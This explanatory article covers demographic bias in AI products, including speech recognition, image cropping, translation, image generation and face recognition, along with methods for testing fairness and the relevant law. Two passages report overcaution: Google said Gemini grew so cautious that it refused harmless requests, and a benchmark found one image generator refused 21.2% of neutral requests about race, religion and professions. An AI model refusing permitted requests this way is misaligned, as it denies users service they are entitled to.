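### Changing how the recogniser weighs sounds and words

A repeated syllable can make a speech recogniser add words. The software transcribed one of Apple's recordings as "what is my brothers add add add address". Mitra and colleagues tried to prevent such errors without retraining the recogniser. They halved the weight on the acoustic model, which gave the language model more influence, and added a penalty for each extra word.

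These two changes cut the word error rate from 19.3% to 14.6% on voice commands from 18 people who stutter. Halving the weight alone cut it to 15.0%, and the penalty alone to 18.8%. For people with a severe stutter, the assistant recognised the purpose of 86% of requests, up from 78%. Similar tuning helped much less with recorded interviews, where the error rate fell from 38.7% to 36.4%, probably because conversation is harder to predict than commands.

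Lea and colleagues used the same method with more data. They tuned the settings on 50 people and tested them on the other 41, whose average error rate fell from 25.4% to 12.4%. Deleting filler words and unlikely repetitions from the transcript lowered it further, to 9.9%. The share of requests that the assistant misunderstood fell from 10.4% to 5.4%. About a third of the participants still had error rates of 10% or more.

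The changes also caused new errors. Among requests that contained a block, 35% had fewer errors after both steps and 5% had more. Lea and colleagues note that deleting repetitions could remove intentional ones, as in "I am so so happy", and that giving the language model more weight could cause more errors on rare words.

Giving the language model more weight also makes the system more likely to turn "he a pastor" into "he's a pastor". The transcript of someone who stutters and speaks African American English might therefore contain fewer invented words but lose some of the speaker's grammar. The effect on accuracy for fluent speakers is also unclear, since Mitra and colleagues report those speakers' error rate (5.65%) only with the original settings.

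### Taking the decision away from the software

In 2018, Twitter began cropping photo previews with a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model scored each part of a photo, and the software centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the cropping seemed to favour white people over Black people.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested Twitter's cropping software for the company. For each pair of groups, they placed randomly chosen photos of one person from each group side by side 10,000 times and recorded which person the software chose. The results in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) imply that it chose women in about 58% of comparisons with men, and white people in about 54% of comparisons with Black people. It chose the white woman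 in about 57% of comparisons between Black and white women.

Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* reported that earlier tests, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, had found no racial or gender bias. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a test would detect a four-point difference only about a fifth of the time.

Because the software always chose the point with the highest score, a tiny difference between two faces could decide the preview. Everyone who posted the same photo got the same crop. Yee and colleagues considered choosing the crop's centre at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be picked. This would have reduced the imbalance but made previews unpredictable. Asking users to pick the centre would have given them full control, but also an extra task with every photo.

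In May 2021, Twitter instead began to show photos of standard shapes in full to everyone, with an accurate preview before posting. The software no longer chose how to crop these photos, so it could not choose badly, and users did not have to do anything. Full photos took up more of the screen, and Twitter had introduced cropping partly so that people could see more posts at a glance. Very tall or wide photos remained difficult, because shrinking them to fit can make them unreadable.

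Google Translate began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation of some sentences that did not specify a gender. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the system for Turkish, in which one model detected these sentences and the translator then produced the two versions. If the versions differed in anything except gender, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, the user saw a single default translation. Google therefore showed both versions for only about 60% of eligible sentences.

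A later method translated the sentence once and then rewrote the result with the other gender, so the two versions were much more likely to match. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) measures bias by how often the system chooses a gender that the original sentence does not specify. For Turkish, the first method reduced this bias by 60% and the new one by 95%. The new method also reduced it by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When Google showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

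These are Google's own figures, and the two versions still leave out people who are neither men nor women. The remedy also depends on software that Google built around the translation model. A newer model that gives only one answer can bring back the masculine default, as recent tests of other systems showed.

Starting with the test version of its phone software released in March 2021, Apple removed Siri's default voice in American English and made people choose from four voices, two male and two female, during setup, according to The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default*. Apple numbered the voices instead of labeling them by gender, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Stops Identifying Siri Voices by Gender* noted. At the time, Alexa had only a female voice and Google Assistant still used one by default, according to The Independent's *Apple stop using ‘female’ or ‘male’ voice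 by default*.

Asking users to choose at set-up reaches everyone, including the many people who never open a settings menu. This works for voices because users can listen to the options and know which they prefer, but few people could make an informed choice of a match threshold. Letting users choose a voice also does not settle UNESCO's concern about how obedient female voices affect listeners, since many users may have kept choosing a female voice.

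### Google's correction to Gemini

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. Google had tuned it to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. But it also did so where this was historically inaccurate, producing images such as racially diverse Nazis from the Second World War, according to Android Authority's *Google pauses AI image generation of people after Gemini creates questionable content* (2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people about three weeks after the launch.

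Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the tuning had not allowed for requests that "should clearly not show a range" of people, and that the model had separately become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He did not say how often either failure occurred.

The prompt "a Nazi soldier in 1943" implies the soldier's race without stating it, while "a doctor" leaves race open. A rule that adds racial variety whenever a prompt does not mention race will treat the two alike. Google had replaced one default with another that also ignored the context. This does not mean that the original default was harmless or that developers cannot correct it, but a correction has to distinguish between details the user left open and those the rest of the request implies.

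Later systems have no common approach. When Balestri asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for "a person" or "someone", it mostly drew white women, so its default no longer produced a range of people. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested four image generators on 1,831 neutral prompts. A language model that can read images scored the results from 0 (least stereotyped) to 5 (most stereotyped).

| Generator | Stereotype score | Requests that returned a picture |
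|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 3.16 | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 100% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 100% |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 3.49 | 99.7% |

GPT Image 2's pictures matched the prompt most often, 99.6% of the time, but they were also the most stereotyped, so a more capable generator does not necessarily have better defaults.

Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score but returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. Its small lead over Stable Diffusion 3 would disappear if the missing pictures had scored an average of just 3.4. Erasing its lead over GPT Image 2 would take an average of about 4.7, which is much less likely. Refusing a request avoids a stereotyped picture, but it also gives worse service to people who want pictures of a religious or ethnic group.

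### A different threshold for each group

A face recognition developer could give each group its own threshold. The table compares three policies for groups A and B from the earlier example, in which strangers in group B get higher similarity scores than those in group A.

| Threshold | False matches per million, A | False matches per million, B | True matches missed, A | True matches missed, B |
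|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 for everyone | 32 | 687 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 32 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 4.0 for A, 4.8 for B | 32 | 32 | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Separate thresholds give both groups the same low false match rate while keeping group A's rate of missed matches low. A developer who used a threshold of 4.8 for everyone would protect group B equally well but miss ten times as many true matches in group A. That loss can lead an organisation to abandon a strict threshold, as British police did within a month.

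However, equalizing false matches makes misses unequal. In a police search, this could still be better for group B overall, because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. It would be worse for a courier in group B who has to pass regular selfie checks. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one failure would be about 13% in group A and 75% in group B. Only a better algorithm could reduce both kinds of error to group A's level for everyone.

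Many people would object that this policy treats two people with the same score differently because of their race. With a score of 4.5, the system would report a match for someone in group A but not for someone in group B. Supporters can answer that this score is stronger evidence of a match in group A, about 27 times as strong in this example, because strangers in group B reach it far more often. This is a good statistical answer, but the policy still faces a legal difficulty, because many countries restrict decisions based explicitly on race more tightly than they restrict common rules with unequal effects.

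The system also needs a group label for each person. Police searching for an unknown suspect would have to guess the suspect's group from the picture. If the software put one person in ten in the wrong group, the average false match rate would be about 97 per million in group B and 29 per million in group A. The ratio between the two rates would fall from 22 to about three.

Some people do not fit any of the groups. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many people have mixed ancestry, and that researchers do not know whether error rates differ between, for example, Vietnamese and Korean people. A single threshold for "Asian" faces could therefore be too strict for some Asian people and too loose for others. The developer would also need a rule for which threshold applies when the two people being compared belong to different groups.

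Asking people for their race would reduce the guessing but create sensitive records that an organisation could leak or misuse. Software that infers race from a face carries a similar risk. Yee and colleagues cite recognition tools built to identify Uighurs, a minority that the Chinese government has placed under mass surveillance.

These objections are much weaker when a product adjusts to an individual instead of a group. A voice assistant can learn how long its owner usually pauses without any information on whether the owner stutters, speaks a second language or thinks before speaking. Individual adjustment is harder in a police search, where the person in the picture is unknown. A strict threshold applied to everyone is easier to defend there, although it will miss more true matches.

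### Settings that people have to find

Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a few pause limits, so that people who rarely block do not have to wait longer. iPhone users can already do something similar by holding down a button while they speak, which keeps the assistant listening until they let go.

In the survey by Lea and colleagues, 27 of the 61 people who stutter said they used a device with this feature, and all 27 found it useful. One liked being able to finish a phrase "without worrying about blocking". But 57 of the 61 owned iPhones, so at least 30 had a phone with the feature but did not report it, probably because many did not know about it.

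An optional remedy helps only the people who find it. If 44% of people like those in Apple's endpointing test, the same share as in the survey, switched to the "mild" threshold, the group's average cut-off rate would fall from 23.8% to about 15.5%, compared with 4.9% if everyone had that threshold. People who had already given up on voice assistants would be among the least likely to discover the setting.

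Those who do look for a setting may find it too limited. Twenty-five of the 61 people in the survey said that wake words, the phrases that activate an assistant, worked for them only sometimes or less often. One wanted to change the wake word to "something I can say easily". At the time, Alexa offered at least five wake words and Google Assistant two, but popular assistants did not let users make up their own. Holding a button avoids the wake word, but this does not work from across the room, and people with limited use of their hands may not be able to do it.

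User controls also leave the work of fixing a default to the people it harms. They have to notice that the product is failing, realise that a setting is responsible, find it and often change it again on their next device, while everyone else gets a suitable setting without doing anything. Controls are still useful where preferences differ, for example on whether a transcript should keep a speaker's repetitions. But they are a poor substitute for a better default where nearly everyone in a group needs the same change.

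Developers can take over some of this work by offering the setting when users need it. Lea and colleagues propose that the first time dictation software detects a likely stutter, it could offer to hide similar repetitions in future. Similarly, if someone repeats a request straight after being cut off, an assistant could offer to wait longer during pauses.

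## How to test a product across demographic groups

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a system's performance separately for each group instead of reporting one average. If a product fails 2% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 20% of the time for the rest, its average failure rate is only 3.8%. Yet organisations use disaggregated evaluation inconsistently, according to *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026), partly because they lack tools that are easy to use and interpret.

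Most of the arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet. The important decisions are which groups, setting and measure to use, and a team should make them before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can pick the ones that make its product look best.

### Naming the use and the harm

Suppose a chain of shops wants cameras that alert staff when a banned person walks in. The team testing them should first list how the system can fail and whom each failure hurts. A missed identification lets a banned person in, while a false alert can lead staff to accuse an innocent customer. The acceptable rate of false alerts depends on how many people pass the cameras. Even at one false alert per 1,000 innocent visitors, a shop with 2,000 visitors a day would have about two every day.

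Testers should choose a measure based on the harm they are checking for. For a voice assistant, the share of requests it cuts off may matter more than the word error rate. The FIDO Alliance's *Bias in biometrics* describes how that industry body certifies remote identity-checking software. The certification checks whether the software rejects the right person more often for some skin tones, ages or genders. This suits a bank, whose honest customers mainly risk being locked out, but the shop chain could not use it to measure false alerts.

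### Choosing groups and intersections

People who experience a product's failures can tell a team which groups and errors to test. In Apple's survey of people who stutter, for example, the most common complaint was that the assistant cut them off. A test on complete recordings would not reveal this problem.

Some faults appear only for people with a particular combination of two characteristics. Lewicki and colleagues tested four commercial services that estimate age from a photo. The table shows the average error, in years, for the Chinese service Face++.

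| Age of person | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 6.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Under 15 | 3.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| 65 and over | 8.8 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

The racial groups differ by about two years at most across all ages, but by more than ten among children. A website that used this service to keep children out would have had a serious problem that neither the results by race nor the overall average revealed. Amazon's service had a different weakness. Its estimates were off by 16 to 22 years for people over 65. These results are several years old, so they illustrate the method better than they describe the current products.

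Testing every intersection quickly becomes expensive. NIST's one-to-one tests, for example, compare 50 groups. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If a team makes ten independent comparisons between groups that do not really differ, each at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A practical compromise is to name a few main comparisons that will decide whether to release the product, and to retest any surprising results from the others.

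### Collecting the test data

The best test data come from people who agreed to take part, were paid and described their own group membership. Many teams instead use software to guess each person's sex or race from a photo. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that more reliable labels make fairness estimates less biased and less variable.

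Wrong demographic labels can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a product fails for 2% of group A and 10% of group B, the groups are equally large, and the labeling software puts one person in five in the wrong group. The team would measure failure rates of 3.6% and 8.4%. The measured gap would be 4.8 percentage points instead of 8, and the ratio would be 2.3 instead of 5.

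Asking people directly about their identities has risks too. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn that revealing this information is not always safe for noncitizens or queer people. They recommend collecting as few attributes as possible and keeping them separate from other data.

Teams can save some work by using one of two existing skin tone scales. "Gender Shades" used a six-point scale that doctors devised to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades. It lets testers distinguish more shades without assigning anyone a race, but it doesn't measure face shape, and lighting can change the shade a rater sees.

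Companies can test speech recognition with Meta's Fair-Speech collection, which has about 26,500 recordings from 593 paid speakers in the United States. Its main advantage is that the speakers reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and first language. However, the recordings are short commands, so a company that makes dictation software for doctors would still need recordings of doctors.

Developers should keep test data separate from anything they used to build the product. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested eight face recognition systems and warns that its results for one are optimistic because the researchers had used that system to build the test set.

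### Testing the setting that ships

Most customers will use the default setting, so a product's main results should come from tests at that setting. Testers should also try the nearby settings that customers are likely to choose. In one of the Essex studies, a significant difference in false alerts appeared at a threshold of 50 but not at 55.

An international standard from 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, covers how to report differences between groups in biometric systems such as face recognition. According to Linghu and colleagues, it recommends calculating each group's error rates at the same threshold. This prevents testers from giving each group its own best threshold when the product will use one threshold for everyone.

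The forensic face comparison study set one threshold for all groups but a different one for each type of image, including passport photos, stills from security cameras and video. Each threshold gave an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but a product with a single default threshold may have a much higher false match rate on one type of image than on another. A team testing such a product should keep the threshold fixed and vary the type of image.

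The study also recorded how often each system failed to process a face at all, which testers can easily leave out. Suppose software cannot use 2% of photos from group A and 10% from group B, and then misses 5% of the true matches among the remaining photos in each group. The system fails about 7% of people in group A and 14.5% in group B, but if the team reports only the second step, both groups appear to have the same 5% error rate.

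### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the shop chain wants to know whether its cameras identify women and men equally often. The team has volunteers walk past a camera and counts each walk as one trial. The number of trials it needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of trials for each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two identification rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time if none existed. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives about 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 trials per group. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

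Rare errors need a different calculation. If the true false-alert rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no false alerts in n independent trials would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 trials. A test with 3,000 innocent visitors and no false alerts is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, if n trials produce no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n.

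| What the team wants to show | Independent trials per group |
|---|---|
| Identification rates of 50% and 60% differ | 385 |
| Identification rates of 50% and 55% differ | 1,560 |
| Two identification rates are within 5 points of each other, if both are really 60% | 2,000 |
| False alerts are below 1 in 1,000, with no errors in the test | 3,000 |
| False alerts are below 1 in 1,000, with two errors in the test | 6,300 |
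| False matches are below 1 in 33,000, with no errors in the test | 100,000 |

A good system can also easily fail the 3,000-trial test. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, it will still produce at least one false alert, and so fail, about 26% of the time. If it must pass for each of four groups, its chance of passing is only 30%. Allowing two errors in 6,300 trials per group raises that chance to about 90%.

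These numbers assume independent trials, but several trials with the same person are not independent. Someone whom a camera misses once is more likely to be missed again. A common correction is:

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's results. Suppose r is 0.3. If 40 people each walk past 25 times, their 1,000 trials are worth only about 122. If 200 people each walk past five times, the 1,000 trials are worth about 455. Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than filming the same people again. The same applies to Fair-Speech, which has about 45 recordings per speaker.

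### Reporting uncertainty

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. The forensic study calculated its intervals with a method called the bootstrap. The researchers drew people at random from the test, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the error rate. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the variation in the error rates shows how much the result depends on who happened to take part. Drawing people instead of single photos accounts for the similarity between photos of the same person.

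Face matching is more complicated because each photo is used in many comparisons. Conti and Clémençon show in *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* that the ordinary bootstrap is not valid for these error rates without a correction that recentres the results. The bootstrap also fails when a test has no errors, because every redrawn sample will have none either and the interval will run from zero to zero. The 3/n rule better reflects the uncertainty in that case.

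Intervals also help testers avoid mistaking a non-significant difference for proof of equal performance. Suppose the shop chain runs 385 trials per group, and the cameras identify 60% of men and 58% of women. The two-point difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 5 points higher for women to 9 points higher for men, so the test has not ruled out a large gap. The second Essex study had the same weakness.

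A test that finds no significant difference between groups may still have missed a real one. *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, an article by the technology trade body techUK, reports that tests found no significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at current police settings. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know the largest gap the tests could have missed.

To show that two groups get similar results, a team has to decide how large a gap it would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. This takes far more data than detecting a large difference, as the 2,000 trials in the table show. A test that is too small will then fail to show similar results instead of seeming to show them, which gives the team a reason to run a larger one.

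### Measures that disagree

Two reasonable measures of fairness can favour different products, even when the error rates are exact. Fime, a company that tests payment and identity technology, worked with academic partners to compare 19 fairness metrics under a range of real-world conditions. Its summary of the research, *When fairness metrics disagree*, reports that different metrics can lead to different conclusions, and that the right one depends on the type of bias. A separate study, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), proposes an index of how much fairness metrics conflict when applied to a face recognition model.

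An invented example shows how this can happen. The table compares the false alerts that two systems produce for every 10,000 innocent visitors.

| | System 1 | System 2 | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 12 | System 1 |
| Women | 10 | 18 | System 1 |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.5 | System 2 |
| Difference | 9 | 6 | System 2 |
| Worst-served group | 10 | 18 | System 1 |

A buyer who looked only at the gap between women and men would choose System 2, although it falsely flags more women and more men than System 1. The choice can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. If System 2 falsely flagged 22 women instead of 18, System 1 would have the smaller difference, but System 2 would still have the ratio closer to 1.

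The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) recalls that the news organisation ProPublica found that the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. According to Lewicki and colleagues, the developer replied that its software was fair by another measure, the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend.

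Both sides could be right, because of how the two measures relate:

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

Here b is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of people with the high-risk label who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders who get the label. If v and t are 60% in both groups, the false positive rate is 40% in a group where half reoffend and 17% in a group where 30% reoffend. With imperfect predictions, no threshold could equalise v, t and the false positive rate unless both groups reoffended at the same rate.

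ISO/IEC 19795-10 gives testers a common way to report results, so a buyer can compare two vendors, but it does not settle such disputes. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), it specifies that testers should report the differences and ratios in groups' error rates, but it prescribes no single fairness score. The FIDO Alliance says the standard also lets testers compare each group with a fixed benchmark instead of with other groups. For the shop chain, a fixed limit on false alerts would correctly favour System 1.

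### Setting a release rule

A release rule states in advance which results would stop the product from shipping. The shop chain's rule could have two parts:

- In every main group, the upper end of the interval for false alerts must be below 1 in 1,000.
- The whole interval for the difference in identification rates between any two main groups must lie within ten percentage points.

The first part protects innocent customers even if the system performs equally badly for every group, and the second limits how much its ability to find banned people can differ between groups. If a result is inconclusive, the team should test more people or delay the release. Setting the exact limits requires judgement, so the people who might be falsely accused should help set them.

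A team can then publish its results in a model card, a short document that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed in 2019. A card describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it worked for different groups. Buyers who would never read a technical paper can use it to see the limits of a test. Raman and colleagues write that model cards are now common, but that researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in the products that others build on the model. A card for a face recognition model therefore cannot replace testing the finished product in the shop where it will be used.

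### Checking after launch

Tests before launch rely on guesses about who will use a product and how. Raman and colleagues classify evaluations by whether they happen before or after launch, use natural or artificial data, and come from inside or outside the company. A developer's benchmark before release can reveal very different problems from a customer's incident report a year later.

Incident reports are useful but incomplete because people report only the harms they recognise. The shop chain could learn more by checking a random sample of alerts and recording which were wrong, what staff did next and, where customers agree, which group they belong to. To find missed identifications, it could have volunteers on the watch list walk past the cameras at intervals. Some faults can be found without demographic data, such as Rite Aid's run of alerts for one person that could not all have been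 correct.

The team should repeat the main tests whenever the model, the default, the cameras or the watch list changes. An update can improve average performance and still make the product worse for one group, as happened with several speech recognisers.

### When one service has many customers

Lewicki and colleagues argue that renting out one ready-made AI service to many organisations makes fairness harder to test for both the provider and the customer. The provider of an age estimator, for example, does not know whether it will be used in a toy shop or a care home, so cannot test it on the right people. The customer knows who those people are but usually can't see the training data. The provider may also update the service without the customer's knowledge.

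Customers of a simple image or speech service can send it their own test data and count the errors without knowing how the model works. But companies that sell complete systems, such as automated job interviews, often restrict outsiders to a limited demonstration. These systems may also combine several models, so even a customer who finds a gap between groups may not be able to tell where it arises.

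The definition of the "best" model is another hidden default in services that automatically build a model from a customer's data. When Lewicki and colleagues tried Microsoft's service on three standard datasets, it chose models for their accuracy alone. In one case, a measure of unequal outcomes between women and men was up to 12 percentage points higher for the chosen model than for an alternative. Fairer models with only slightly lower accuracy existed. Google's equivalent gave customers only the final model, so they could not choose another.

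Customers abroad can also receive a provider's chosen definition of fairness along with its product. Lewicki and colleagues cite a review of companies that sell hiring assessments. Every company that made concrete claims about fairness referred to a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. British and EU law have no such rule, so a customer in London could receive a certificate of fairness that does not address the customer's legal duties.

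To reduce these problems, a buyer can ask for a contract that gives it test results for each demographic group at the default setting, the right to run and publish its own tests, and notice before each update. A small business may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a reason to make providers publish their results.

### Who should test a general-purpose model

The problem is greatest for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because they have so many possible uses. Raman and colleagues propose different duties for providers, which make a model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it in their own work.

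| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Study or test | How choices in training affect fairness later on | How the finished system treats groups, before and after launch |
| Disclose | Which organisations use the model, and in what fields | Users' social groups, how the system personalises answers, and what people use it for |

They do not ask providers to remove all bias from a model, partly because the same ability can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred Black people from buying a house. Providers should still fix flagrant problems, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

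Knowing who uses a model would help investigators trace a fault. If three employers reject the same applicant, the cause could be three separate decisions or one model that all three use. Raman and colleagues accept that some of this information is sensitive, and suggest that companies could give demographic data only to auditors and government agencies.

The proposal's weakness is that it gives much of the testing to deployers, which Lewicki and colleagues found often lack the expertise and access to do it. A hospital can test whether a model summarises women's and men's records differently, but it would be wasteful for a thousand hospitals to repeat a basic test of names or dialects that the provider could run once. Providers should therefore run and publish general tests at their default settings, and deployers should test how they use the model. Raman and colleagues allow for this, since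 they want providers to report general links between a model's behaviour and social groups. A company such as OpenAI, which supplies models to others and runs its own chatbot, would have both duties.

### What the law requires

British public bodies already have a duty to look for bias. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Edward Bridges challenged the force's trials of live face recognition. The Court of Appeal found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect different groups. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

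The Court of Appeal said it had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The lower court had counted this in the force's favour, but the appeal judges thought that put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make public bodies check for bias. They added that the duty does not require them to do the impossible.

Under the ruling, a public body cannot delegate the duty or rely on a supplier's broad assurances, according to slides by the lawyer Goulding (2021). Having an officer check each match does not satisfy the duty, which also applies to trials. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a government blog post, concluded that the ruling could have significant implications for public bodies' use of algorithms in general.

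Compliance has been uneven. The data protection regulator's audits of five police forces found that checks on accuracy and bias were among the areas that still needed urgent attention six years after the ruling (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, August 2026).

The face recognition law the government announced in November 2026 would go further. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The list does not mention disability. The planned watchdog could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

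These plans are not yet law. On 17 November, before the bill had reached Parliament, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed their direction in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how the government would enforce the rules on businesses, how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

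The Home Office also announced that police forces could start using a new algorithm to search custody images in 2027, and described it as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". No test can prove that an algorithm is without bias. A good test can show that any gap between groups is probably smaller than a specified size, at a specified threshold and for a specified kind of photo. The new law would be more useful if it required testers to state all three.

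The European Union's AI Act will require the data used for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. Raman and colleagues note that an early draft required error-free data, while the final version requires this only as far as possible. Developers will also have to tell customers, where appropriate, how well a system performs for the groups it is meant for.

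These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime, so a company that waits until 2027 to test its products could still face a claim like the Uber Eats courier's.

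### Whether error rates predict harm

Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, now doubts that we can learn much about fairness by measuring an algorithm. He argues that its statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, because that also depends on the institution using the algorithm.

In Kentucky, judges began to use risk scores when they set bail, and white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient while those in racially mixed cities changed less, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

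Testing the software alone can miss differences in how its use affects each group. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and a city has 500 of each. If the release rate rises for both groups by ten percentage points in the county and two in the city, it rises by about seven points for white defendants overall and three for Black defendants.

Narayanan also argues that a focus on gaps between groups can distract from worse problems. A tool that scored everyone at random could pass a bias audit and still be a bad way to choose staff. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed a bias audit, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether it predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

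The objection is strongest where a person acts on the software's output. The shop chain's team should therefore test both the cameras and what guards do after an alert, for instance by staging false alerts with volunteers from different groups and comparing how often guards stop them. The team should also ask whether the cameras reduce theft enough to justify any false accusations.

The argument is weaker when the software's error is itself the harm. A voice assistant that cuts off people who stutter harms them regardless of what any institution does next. Narayanan does not claim otherwise, because his essay covers only systems that make decisions about people.

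Error rates still matter in the cases Narayanan does discuss. The Kentucky researchers could blame the judges' responses only because they had also considered whether the scores were biased. A team can also find a gap in error rates before anyone gets hurt, while the effects on people's lives may take years to appear. Narayanan's textbook describes fairness metrics as diagnostics that can signal discrimination, and advises against treating them as constraints to satisfy. A release rule does treat them as constraints, but it fits most of his argument if the team treats passing as the minimum for launch and keeps checking what happens to the people the system flags.
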